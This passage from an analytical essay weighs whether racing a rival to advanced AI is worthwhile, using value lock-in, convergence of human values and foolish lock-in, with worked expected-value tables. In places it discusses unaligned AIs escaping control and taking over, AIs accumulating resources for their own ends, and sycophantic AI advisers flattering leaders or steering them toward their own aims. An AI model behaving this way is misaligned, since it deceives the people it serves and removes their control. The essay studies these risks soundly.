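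MacAskill also describes attempts to eliminate competing values by force. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, which Elizabeth I outlawed a few years later. Pol Pot abolished religion in Cambodia and purged his own party, but his regime lasted less than four years. These cases are good evidence that rulers try to entrench their values, but much weaker evidence that they succeed. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022) calls it contentious to see a general pattern of early plasticity and later rigidity in history.

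In the Chinese case, values outlived the dynasty that adopted them. Institutions can also last while values change. Americans have kept their Constitution for more than two centuries, but it once protected slavery and now forbids it. Power can also stay with the same group. Formation Research, a non-profit that studies lock-in, gives the example of North Korea, which the Kim family has ruled since 1948. Such a family could in principle rule for ever even if all its other values changed, as long as it still believed that it should rule.

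The racing argument depends on the rival's values lasting, not just its government. Forethought thinks a dictator would be less likely than other people to reconsider his values, since nobody could make him listen to opposing arguments. New technology could also help a lasting regime preserve its values. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Later rulers might design their subjects to agree with them, and so have no need to spy on them. A zealot might alter his own mind so that no evidence could weaken his faith.

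### Competition and drift

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not make values stable or put anyone in charge. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their aims often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it stops working well as the things around it change. Immortals could also keep competing without any of them taking over.

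Finnveden and colleagues have a good answer on the stability of values. Their institution would rely on resets and constant checking, and it could consult its founders, which no city has ever been able to do. Their answer about control is weaker, because they assume a dominant institution without showing that one will arise. Hanson thinks that only a sudden leap by a single AI could plausibly produce one, and he doubts that this will happen. He adds that any power on Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here", but that limit is too distant to matter to someone deciding whether to race.

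If no single power takes over, the early leaders' values might still persist. A capable AI could act as the most ruthless competitor would, gather resources, and use them to pursue its own values later. Its values would then make no difference to its success, so competition would not change the original mixture of values. But such an AI has to take time to make sure that its copies and successors share its values, so an AI that doesn't care what its successors value can spread faster. If careful AIs grow by 2% a year and careless ones by 3%, the ratio of careless to careful AIs grows by a factor of about 17,000 over a thousand years. Complete carelessness is also a disadvantage, since AIs whose successors resemble them more closely leave more descendants like themselves. Competition might therefore favour AIs that are moderately faithful in passing on their values, in which case values would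 continue to drift.

A dominant winner could forbid such contests, though its own branches and distant colonies might still compete. Competition could also end because there was nothing left to take. Forethought points out that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. If so, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely without ruling anyone else, and a lead of a few years at the right moment could matter for a very long time.

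If competition continues, it might produce better values than one would expect. Human affection, fairness and anger at cheats probably arose because groups that cooperate do better than loners. AIs with roughly equal power, which deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated, might develop something similar. Sceptics answer that an AI could cooperate out of pure calculation and betray its partners as soon as it would benefit. They add that its partners need not include humans, just as people have long been kind to each other without being kind to the animals they farm. The sceptics' argument is stronger, but it doesn't support racing, because the values gap is zero if competition would produce the same bad values whoever finished first.

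Hanson also warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition could freeze values in place, probably faster than competition would. A winner that took control to prevent bad lock-in would create this danger.

### Keeping some influence after losing

People who talk about winning the future often assume that anyone who doesn't win gets nothing. Grace questions this in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a post on her blog, world spirit sock stack. She imagines AIs that have unusual values but are too weak to take over the world. They might do better to promote those values openly, by writing or by talking to billions of users, than to wait for a slim chance of total power. She suggests that taking over 1% of the world might yield 1% of the future in expectation.

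In a fair game of chance, a player with 1% of the chips ends up with all of them 1% of the time, so Grace's estimate is reasonable if influence changes hands at random. If a large share helps its owner gain more, as it would with self-accelerating research, 1% of the world is worth less than 1% of the future. Grace presents the idea as a passing thought and isn't sure whether the true figure is higher or lower.

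Any influence the loser keeps narrows the values gap. Suppose a future entirely under the rival's values would be half as good as one entirely under one's own, so that e is 0.5. If the winner gets 80% of the influence, the loser keeps 20% and value is proportional to influence, one's own victory is worth 0.9 and the rival's is worth 0.6, so the gap falls to about 0.33. Racing required a gap of 0.48 in the first worked example of the previous section, so the original gap would just justify racing but the narrower one would not.

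### What a shorter lock-in does to the case for racing

How long the rival's values last matters even more. Suppose they last for T years of an N-year future, each year counts equally, and afterwards the world does as well as if one's own side had won. The gap then shrinks to e × T/N. If the rival's values last fifty years out of a million, T/N is 1/20,000, and racing in the worked example is justified only if each of those years loses 9,600 times the value of a good year. If they last forever, the loss per year needs to be only about half the value of a good year.

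Someone who cares mostly about people now alive could object that 50 years of tyranny would take up much of those people's lives. That is a serious reason to oppose a tyrant, but it is separate from the argument that the winner fixes the long-run future, and a disaster could kill the same people.

Nobody knows how long a rival's values would last. Suppose they last forever with probability q and otherwise fade too soon to matter. The gap is then q times what it would be if they were certain to last. If permanent rule by the rival would waste 80% of the future's value, racing in the worked example is justified only if q is above 60%. If the rival is also careless, as in the variation where the break-even gap was 0.21, that threshold falls to about 26%.

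This calculation may understate the harm of the rival winning, because a temporary regime can have lasting effects. Forethought suggests the American founders might turn out to be an example. If the United States wins the race and AI-run institutions later enforce its liberal ideas, the founders will have helped shape the distant future without having kept power. A bad regime that lasted 50 years could do the same if it decided who got the first star systems or which ideas went into the first AI-enforced treaties.

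A defender of racing can also use doubts about permanence to question how bad an AI disaster would be. Unaligned AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. If nobody can predict whether one human government would shape the distant future better than another, it is hard to see how anyone could predict that the AIs would do worse. One answer is that people under a bad government remain human and might recover better values, whereas the AIs might never have had such values. Forethought accepts that human futures may resemble each other more than they resemble a future run by AIs, but thinks human futures could still differ dramatically in value.

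## Whether humans with vast capability would want similar things

*Convergence* is the claim that different people, given enough knowledge, time and capability, would come to want similar outcomes. If this held for any two people who might win the race, it would matter little which of them won or how long the winner's values lasted. Testing the claim requires specifying who would converge, on what, by what process, and whether they would act on their conclusions.

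Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) has the most precise version of the question, which is whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about. They would do so through *reflection*, in which people learn, argue and reconsider their values before acting on them. The claim that they would assumes that nobody has already locked in something bad, since reflection would then come too late.

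A person's motive matters as much as their belief. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she thinks it's the best thing she can do. If she learned that something else was better, she might switch to it, or she might keep helping the poor because they are who she cares about. More reflection would change what she does only if she is willing to switch. If powerful people were generally willing to switch and would all find the right answer, even a global dictator would have a good chance of making a future at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly reach. Forethought found that a surprising number of its draft readers believed this.

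The racing argument requires comparing only the two possible winners. If they would come to want the same thing, the values gap, e, is 0, even if both would be mistaken. The relevant views are those of the few people who would control the winning AI. Other citizens' conclusions matter only if those citizens still have some influence.

Two cases help test the arguments. In the first, a ruler wants his enemies punished forever. In the second, one kind person thinks digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, matter as much as humans do, while another equally kind person thinks they are tools.

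### Shared human nature

Humans have similar bodies, genes and brains. People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their moral disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could settle many factual questions and point out plain mistakes in reasoning, so these disagreements should shrink.

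The ruler's hatred might rest partly on false beliefs, for example that his enemies betrayed him or that mercy would cause a revolt. Correcting those beliefs might soften him. But the wish for revenge is as much a part of human nature as sympathy is, so shared human nature gives no reason to expect that his sympathy would be stronger.

The two kind people may disagree about whether a computer can feel anything, which is at least partly a factual question. Even if they agreed that digital minds are conscious, they could still disagree about whether it is wrong to own one that enjoys its work, or to switch one off. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that simply being generous isn't safe either. If digital minds had full voting rights, they could soon outvote everyone else, which would be a catastrophe if there is something distinctively important about human values.

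Much of today's agreement may also be shallow. Health and money help people achieve almost any aim, so people can agree that both are valuable without sharing aims. Hedonists think a life goes well if it feels good, and preference theorists think it goes well if the person gets what she wants, but both want to cure diseases. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would have to choose between the two theories. The hedonist's ideal might be unbroken bliss in which nobody wants anything much, and the preference theorist might see little value in that. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stops, then end in towns on opposite sides of the map.

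People also agree partly because they face pressure to conform. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church in the 19th century, until the US government put the church under intense pressure to end it. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A winner with complete control of the world would face no such pressure, so some of the moderation that rivals show today might disappear.

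### Abundance

Another argument for convergence is that although people are selfish, their selfish wants are easy to satisfy. Someone who has all the dinners they can eat can still help one more stranger, so on this view people would be expected to spend a growing share of their money on others as they get richer.

Suppose each doubling of what someone spends on herself adds the same satisfaction, while each dollar she gives away adds a small, fixed amount. Even if she cares so little about others that she keeps her entire first million dollars, she will give away everything beyond that, which is 99.9% of a billion-dollar fortune. Forethought expects the people who make decisions after advanced AI arrives to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a ruler who wanted a whole galaxy for himself could still leave nearly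 everything to other people.

By this reasoning, most resources will eventually go toward wants that have no limit. These wants can be selfish. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or want to make as many happy copies of himself as possible. Others might want to collect galaxies, build shrines to themselves, or have larger works of art than a rival.

Billionaires' current giving is a little evidence that people keep finding selfish uses for money long after they have satisfied their ordinary needs. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. However, some may plan to give more later, and none is anywhere near rich enough to test the argument properly.

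Abundance would not stop the ruler from punishing his enemies, since imprisoning them forever would take a negligible share of his resources. At best, he would leave the rest of the universe to people who would do something good with it. At worst, he would make more and more copies of his enemies to punish as his resources grew.

Abundance makes the kindly pair's disagreement more important, because digital minds would probably far outnumber biological people, and how they are treated would affect most of the future. The one who thinks of them as tools might agree to treat them well if she had to give up little and the other offered something in return, but the loser of a race may have nothing to offer.

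Generous people who want to help others in the distant future have a reason to invest now instead of spending, so their share of the world's wealth could slowly grow. But selfish people and fanatics can also be patient, and if the winner of the race hands out the galaxies early, the savers will not have time to build up a larger share.

### Moral truth

According to *moral realism*, moral questions have right answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If so, people who thought carefully enough might all find those answers, as mathematicians do with theorems. Philosophy's slow progress so far would not rule this out, because human brains may be, as Bostrom suggests, as badly suited to philosophy as dogs are to walking on their hind legs. With advanced AI, each person could run billions of simulations of herself, each reflecting for millions of years from a different starting point.

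Forethought accepts that if moral realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But it expects the moral truth to be strange, and so further from what people already want to do. Some philosophers think that anyone who believes an act is wrong must be less inclined to do it. If so, people have a reason to avoid finding out whether what they want to do is wrong, just as they may avoid a lecture on giving to charity. Others think a person can hold a moral belief without feeling any inclination to act on it, like someone who agrees that he ought to give more and doesn't.

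The ruler might therefore never learn of a moral truth that condemned him. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and he could do the same with AI advisers. If one told him that he would forgive his enemies after a million years of thought, he might regard that future self as a stranger. Forethought gives the gentler example of someone who buys his partner a birthday present even though he may suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead him to spend the money on somebody else. Explaining the reasons for such a change of mind might not help if they took a million years to understand. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

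The kind pair have a much better chance of wanting similar things. If both want to do whatever is right by digital minds, and there is a fact about what that is, we can reasonably hope that they would find it and act on it.

If there are no moral facts, two people could correct every mistake and still disagree about which future is best. Each might say it is the one she would want after ideal reflection, but they would have to decide what makes reflection ideal. One might trust her strongest intuitions while the other preferred a simple theory, and they might differ over how far reflection should be able to take them from their original views. Even if they agreed that only pleasure mattered, they would have to choose which experiences were best, and what sizes and types of brain or computer produced them most efficiently. There are vast numbers of possible answers, and without moral facts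 nothing outside the two people would lead them to the same one.

### Whether small differences could ruin the future

Many writers on AI risk think that even a slight error in an AI's values could be disastrous. Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning should not apply to differences between people. On this reasoning, two sets of values can rank ordinary outcomes in nearly the same order, but their rankings may be almost unrelated for futures very unlike ordinary life. A powerful agent with one set of values searches an enormous range of possible futures, most of them unfamiliar in this way, for the one it likes best. That future may then be no better than a random one by the other set of values.

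The argument depends heavily on whether the rankings separate at the extremes. If scores on the two sets of values followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9 everywhere, an outcome ten standard deviations above the mean on one would, on average, be nine above the mean on the other, and there would be little to worry about. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument needs a fuller account of when and why the correlation fails.

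Carlsmith gives some examples of people whose values lead to very different futures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the future would lose all its value if it repeated one perfect experience for ever, or if everyone lived happily in a simulated world without contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with such futures. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, resemble negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. These people are unusual and their theories are unusually systematic, so the examples show that human values can diverge this far, but not that most would.

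Carlsmith also quotes Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, on why an AI's goals might go wrong. Soares expects the first artificial minds to have a tangle of conflicting impulses, and their final goals to depend on the details of how they resolve those conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects mistaken predictions but not mistaken goals. Both points seem to apply to humans too. People start out with values closer to each other's than to an AI's, but nobody has shown that those values are close enough for people with vast capability to want similar things.

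Taken to its limit, the argument leads people to distrust everyone except themselves, and then to distrust their own future selves, who might read a book or fall in love and come to want something slightly different. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion and thinks its assumptions are open to question. A reader of his essay also objects that if it were bad for a person to share the world with others whose values differed, ordinary population growth would be bad for her too, but it is doubtful that she would be better off with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. This is a good objection as long as people share power, but it doesn't help with a race for sole control, because the benefits of having neighbours come from trade and mutual restraint, and a sole ruler may need neither.

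If small differences in values do remove nearly all of a future's value, an American victory would be nearly worthless to most Americans too, because their values differ from one another's. To favour racing on these grounds, one has to think that compatriots would converge with each other but not with foreigners. Forethought mentions this possibility, but argues that if only a very narrow range of futures is good, no set of shared human preferences is precise enough to lead people there. Something in the world itself would have to lead them there, and it would presumably lead foreigners there too. If a broad range of futures is good, compatriots need not agree exactly, but many foreigners would probably also be close enough.

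Forethought also considers whether a lack of convergence would justify seeking personal power. Suppose a person starts with a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. By her own standards, the future gains about a millionth of the value it would have if she ruled everything. Now suppose instead that humans, aliens and AIs would tend to converge, and that the future would on average reach 10% of its potential if humanity survived. She could then do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000. Forethought thinks a person who devoted her life to this could raise it by more. The comparison is less useful for a government, which might multiply its power far more than a hundredfold by winning a race.

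### Adding and multiplying

The loss from a partial disagreement depends on how the things people care about combine. Suppose five things matter, perhaps happiness, freedom, fairness, variety and the treatment of digital minds. The two sides disagree enough that the rival would achieve only 80% as much of each as one's own side would. If the value of the future is the average of the five, the rival's victory is worth 80% of one's own, and e is 0.2. If it is their product, the rival's victory is worth 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, and e is about 0.67.

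In the first worked example, racing was worthwhile only if e exceeded 0.48. The same disagreement therefore falls below that threshold if value adds up and exceeds it if value multiplies. The result also depends on the number of things, since multiplying gives a gap of 0.49 with three but only 0.36 with two, which is below the threshold.

Treating a future's value as the product of several factors appeals to people because it explains how a single flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a world full of happy, free clones, which might be far from ideal because it lacks variety. They also describe a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression. Her wellbeing may be closer to an average person's than to that of someone without the problem. In a simple model that multiplies five factors, each equally likely to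 take any value from 0 to 1, the average future is worth only about 0.03 of the maximum, and about one in a thousand reaches nearly half of it.

These examples support multiplication less than they seem to. A future might be worthless if it completely lacked one essential thing, but it doesn't follow that several moderate shortfalls compound. Another possible rule is that a future is only as good as its weakest element. The table shows the values gap under each rule.

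| What the rival achieves, compared with one's own side | Average | Product | Weakest element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of each thing | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% of each thing | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 50% of each thing | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| All of four things and none of the fifth | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row could describe the kindly pair. They agree completely about four things, but if one is right about digital minds, the other would get the fifth thing entirely wrong. That mistake would lose either 20% of the future's value or all of it, depending on which rule is correct, and they may disagree about the rule too.

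A bet can help someone judge whether such a large gap is believable. Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value by the gambles a person should accept. If e is 0.67, she should prefer a 34% chance that her own side wins and a 66% chance of disaster to a guaranteed win for the rival with an aligned AI. Many people who call a rival's values much worse than their own would probably refuse that bet.

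The example also assumes that one's own side has perfect values. Suppose instead that one's own side would achieve 90% of what is possible on each of the five things, and the rival 80%, by the standards that members of one's own side would hold after reflection. If value multiplies, the two futures are worth about 0.59 and 0.33. The gap, as a share of the better future's value, is then 0.45, and racing is no longer worthwhile.

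The ruler adds something bad to the future instead of leaving out something good. If one subtracts the bad from the good, a prison for a million people hardly matters in a universe with trillions of happy people. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more natural to weigh goods and bads separately, which changes the result if there is a limit to how much the goods can count. Suppose a happy society around a single star achieves half of all possible good. If the same scale applies to bads, a prison with one star's worth of suffering cancels half the value of the future, however many happy galaxies surround it. The gap is then about 0.5, and racing to stop the ruler is barely worthwhile. If there is no limit to how much suffering counts, his victory could be worse than disaster.

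A chance of convergence reduces all these gaps. If there is a probability c that both winners would come to want the same future, the expected gap is multiplied by 1 − c. In the case where value multiplies and the gap is 0.67, racing is worthwhile only if c is below about 29%. Suppose one's own side would certainly reflect and act on its conclusions, while the rival has an 80% chance of reflecting seriously, a 60% chance of then reaching the same conclusions and a 60% chance of acting on them. Then c is also about 29%, so the decision is evenly balanced even though each step is fairly likely.

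### What present attitudes can show

Recent history seems to favour convergence in values. Forethought reports that the World Values Survey has found that societies tend to move from traditional towards secular values as they industrialise and then come to depend on knowledge-based work. They also start to care less about survival and more about self-expression. Most non-democracies now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago.

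The trend towards liberal values may have causes that would not outlast a race. Perhaps liberal countries just happened to industrialise first and win the largest wars. Perhaps modern economies reward liberal attitudes, but human labour may have no economic value once AI can do all the work. Global trade also gives countries a reason to conform, but a country that controlled everything would not need to trade. People who grew up with modern values are also likely to count any movement towards those values as progress.

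Other trends look worse, at least by some standards. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Someone who thinks it is good to create more happy lives might also regret that families have become smaller. If American women had continued to have at least four children on average, the United States would now have more than a billion people.

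Past moral progress has depended heavily on oppressed people, who argued, went on strike and built political movements. Chickens cannot do this, and digital minds might not, because their makers could design them never to complain. The usual sources of progress may therefore never resolve a disagreement between two kind people about how to treat chickens or digital minds.

Surveys that found growing differences between countries would be no better as a guide to values after reflection. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after walking ten metres each, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. If each step of reflection goes in a random direction, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 times as many steps leaves them about 100 times as far apart. If moral truth draws both towards one place, they may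 end up together even if they started far apart. An experiment in which people discussed their values for a weekend would record only the first few steps. The participants might later choose different AI advisers or redesign their own minds, which would let their values change in many more ways.

Informed opinion is unsettled too. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average if humanity survived. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and compromise, then settled on a range of 5% to 10% after studying them further. His estimate rose at least fivefold in response to arguments, with almost no new data.

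### A bad human winner and an unaligned AI

Yudkowsky would accept the worked examples' value of 0 for disaster, since he thinks a future without a detailed inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. To him, arguing about which humans should control AI is like fighting over a poisoned banana. Evolution gave humans affection, curiosity and a sense of fair play, while developers train AIs to succeed at tasks. An AI might learn to do the tasks without caring about any of those things, and might then fill the galaxies with uninteresting objects, with no conscious being there to see them. The differences between human winners look small compared with that outcome.

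Carlsmith also expects that a great many humans would do much better than such an AI, both by sparing other people and by making the future pleasant to live in. But he doubts that the theoretical arguments explain why. If human minds are tangled too, and reality doesn't correct human goals either, humans and AIs differ only in degree. He adds that if people become harmless once they have satisfied their selfish wants, developers might be able to give AIs wants that are just as easy to satisfy.

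A human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover. Contests for power favour the ruthless, so the people most likely to seize sole power are not typical humans. Developers, by contrast, try to train AIs to be considerate, and some of that training might survive in a system that escaped their control. Cruelty also requires an interest in the victims. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have no use for an everlasting prison. A human ruler might build one out of a human concern with loyalty and revenge. Sharing human concerns makes most human winners better than an indifferent AI, but it could make the worst of them far worse.

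This comparison affects the threshold for racing. Let u be the value of a future under an unaligned AI, on the scale where one's own victory is worth 1. In the first worked example, racing is worthwhile if e exceeds 0.48 × (1 − u). If u is 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.33. If the AI's future would be worse than extinction, at −0.5, the threshold rises to 0.71. If the rival's victory would be worse than the AI's, e always exceeds the threshold, so anyone who expects that has a reason to race. But ruthless people could also take control of one's own side, and if they would rule as badly as the rival, racing would change only who rules and how likely disaster is.

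The cause of convergence also matters. If humans would converge because of what they have in common, but AIs would not converge with them, e is small but disaster is just as bad, which makes racing harder to justify. If a moral truth would lead every capable mind to the same values, the long-run future would be equally good whoever won, even an unaligned AI. The values argument for racing would then have to rest entirely on the possibility that no such truth exists. An AI might still kill everyone alive before it learned that doing so was wrong, and that danger counts against racing whether or not such a truth exists.

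## Foolish lock-in

Grace's friends argued that even if a rival's values are no worse in the end, the rival might be more foolish than one's own side. Foolish lock-in happens when people give lasting control of the future to values they would reject after more thought.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the underlying mistake with a simple example. Fred can have one of two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and uses *volition* for what Fred would want if he knew better, which is box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In a foolish lock-in, the whole future depends on the choice, and Fred never gets to choose again.

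Two other failures can look like foolish lock-in. If Fred asks for box A and the AI brings him something else, alignment has failed. If he wants a box of horrors and would still want it after learning everything about it, his values are bad even after reflection. Better engineering can fix an alignment failure, and time to think can prevent foolish lock-in, but neither helps with values that stay bad after any amount of thought. In that case, other people can only bargain with Fred or keep him from power.

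An outsider may be unable to tell which failure is happening. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when in fact Fred just hates him. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That person would be horrified by the murder, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. If Fred had been content with his hatred, his volition might have included the murder.

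The arguments for convergence are about where people would end up if they kept thinking, but they don't show that people will. Two sides that would agree after a thousand years can still lock in opposite things next year. The friends' argument can therefore hold even if convergence is true, but the friends have to show that the rival is more likely to be foolish, or that its foolish choices would be worse.

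### Five ways it could happen

An AI might carry out an order too literally. Yudkowsky raises this objection to giving an AI a short list of moral principles. If humans have 245 separate concerns and the programmers manage to transfer only ten, the AI would sacrifice any of the other 235 that got in the way. He mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from danger and distress but disregard their liberty. This is a failure of alignment if the robots' makers meant to include liberty, but foolish lock-in if they meant exactly what they wrote and forgot about it.

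An AI that asked questions first would catch many such mistakes, provided its owner listened. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a genie tries to explain why a wish is dangerous, and the wisher, Fred, indignantly tells it to stop talking back and follow orders. Leaders who are used to obedience, or who have an official doctrine they can copy straight into a machine, seem more likely to do the same. But liberals also have favourite principles that they might get wrong. When a reader worried that a majority might override inalienable rights, Yudkowsky replied that if he wrote down ten such rights, he would get at least three wrong.

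A winner might also entrench itself in a hurry because it fears losing power. Its lead may last only a few months, and it cannot rely on a rival's promise not to catch up. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and others, describes the same problem as a cause of war: a declining power may attack a rising one because it does not trust the rising power to keep its promises once it is stronger. A winner in this position might prefer values it can lock in today to better ones it may never get the chance to choose.

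Leaders can also fear their own countrymen. A dictator who expects to die if he loses power has a strong reason to make his rule permanent. An elected government has less to fear, but it may have only a year or two before the next election. If racing makes the rival speed up too, whoever wins may have a smaller lead and so more to fear. Fear therefore gives little reason to prefer one side unless its leaders are much more secure than the other side's.

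Some ideologies forbid their followers to reconsider anything. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and others, defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. It describes fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The certainty matters most for foolish lock-in, because people who believe their leader or party is infallible have no reason to set time aside for reflection, and may treat the suggestion as treason. Rudolf Hess said that Hitler was always right, and a Khmer Rouge slogan said that their organisation could not make mistakes. A commenter defending the paper adds that a conqueror who wants only power would, in principle, be open to reflection and compromise.

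Some fanatics would abandon their beliefs if they examined them, so locking in those beliefs would be foolish. Althaus and his co-authors warn that others might keep their values even after ideal reflection. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment and analysed the responses of the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. Some participants agreed that people should create hell if it doesn't exist, and said in separate questions that the worst people should suffer forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. This group made up 11–14% of the samples in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

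The survey's samples came from online panels, and the questions may have changed meaning in translation. Many participants also contradicted themselves between questions. These contradictions make the survey a poor guide to what participants would want after reflection, but they also suggest that many had never thought about the subject. If the winner of the race held such opinions and acted hastily, it could do terrible harm, when a year of thought might have changed its mind.

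By the essay's rough estimate, 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of the world's population, are fanatics, though the number depends heavily on where one draws the line. Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan seem to be the only authoritarian states clearly under fanatical rule. Together they produce about 0.5% of the world's output, and Althaus and his co-authors think it next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI. The rivals that differ most clearly from one's own side in fanaticism are therefore the least likely to win the race.

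*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also describes a mild form of fanaticism as part of human nature. One reader objects that confident liberal worldviews can be dangerous too, citing the killing of between 500,000 and 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. The example shows that people who believe in freedom can support mass killing, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would refuse to reconsider afterwards.

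Leaders' personalities matter as well as their beliefs. Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. A sadist who locks in the future he wants may not be making a mistake by his own standards. But he usually needs followers, and the same lock-in can be foolish for them, since many might be horrified, on reflection, by what they had helped to make permanent.

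Democracies have an advantage here because a would-be tyrant has to dismantle courts, elections and public expectations of liberty, while an autocrat already has most of what he needs. The advantage disappears if the people who control the AI can escape those checks. Althaus et al. think the risk of a coup using AI may be especially high in the United States, because a few companies there have the most advanced systems.

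Bad advice could also mislead a winner who sincerely tried to reflect. On a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill observes that people already ask AIs how to act and what to think about politics. A leader who consults an AI that has learned to please its users may become more certain with every conversation and mistake that certainty for the result of careful thought. Althaus and his co-authors imagine a sycophantic AI that confirms a believer's scripture by building a heaven and a hell and presenting them as God's work. This scenario is very speculative, but flattering AI tools have already contributed to delusions in some users.

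Human advisers flatter too, especially in movements whose members compete to prove their loyalty. Some advisers, human or AI, might go further and steer the leader towards their own aims. An AI that did this would be misaligned, but alignment work would not stop a human minister from doing it.

Leaders who punish bad news will hear less of it, so an open society should be less vulnerable to foolish lock-in. A regime that makes its AIs repeat official doctrine may also fall behind one whose AIs look for the truth. However, the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons by allowing honest inquiry where it needed results, and a similar regime could have AIs that tell its leaders the truth about missiles while flattering their moral views. Americans are also at risk, since many language models already flatter their users and most of the leading AI companies are American.

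Finally, a winner might lock in its values through decisions that looked like ordinary administration. It would have to decide who may settle other star systems, what rights digital minds have, and who will succeed the present rulers. For example, a government that needed support might promise distant galaxies to its allies, and a century later nobody could take them back. MacAskill's *Better Futures* lists AI rights, space governance and collective decision-making as areas where people could try to improve the future.

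Yudkowsky gives an example of a choice that looks harmless but cannot be reversed. An AI could look for what humanity as a whole would want, or it could give each person what that person would want. He says the shared system could later become an individual one by vote, but the individual system could never become a shared one. The individual system would also settle in advance who counts as an individual. If an AI worked out what a six-month-old baby would want from the baby's mind alone, and acted only on that, the baby might never grow into a human adult, because that expectation comes from the parents.

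One's own side may be more at risk of foolish lock-in than the rival. A country that respects contracts and property would feel bound by a bad bargain its founders had made, while an arbitrary ruler could cancel it. He could cancel a good bargain just as easily, so this doesn't make him a better winner of the race. But the rule of law protects people from foolish lock-in only if they think carefully before making binding agreements.

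### What haste does to the calculation

Suppose 1 is the value of an aligned victory for one's own side followed by careful reflection. Each side might instead lock in something foolish:

| | Chance of foolish lock-in | Value if that happens | Value otherwise | Expected value of victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own side | 50% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Rival | 70% | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.305 |

With the chances of each side's aligned victory from the first worked example, the expected value is:

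- racing: 0.56 × 0.60 + 0.24 × 0.305 ≈ 0.409
- not racing: 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.305 ≈ 0.407

Racing wins very narrowly. The values gap is 0.49, and racing needed a gap of about 0.48.

Most of this gap comes from foolish lock-in. If both sides were certain to reflect, the gap would be only 0.1. If convergence made the rival's values after reflection as good as one's own, but the chances of foolish lock-in stayed the same, the gap would still be 0.44. Racing would then be only slightly worse than not racing, so even full convergence would not settle the matter decisively.

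The calculation so far assumes that racing doesn't change either side's chance of foolish lock-in. Grace's spreadsheet also gives each player a tendency towards "stupid near-term lock-ins", which depends on the player and on whether its AI is safe, but not directly on how much it hurried. But haste might leave less time for thinking. If racing raises one's own chance of foolish lock-in from 50% to 70%, the value of one's own victory falls from 0.60 to 0.44, and the expected value of racing falls to 0.320, below the 0.407 expected from not racing. Even a rise of half a percentage point would be enough to reverse the original result, as would a rise of one percentage point in the rival's chance if racing made the rival hurry too.

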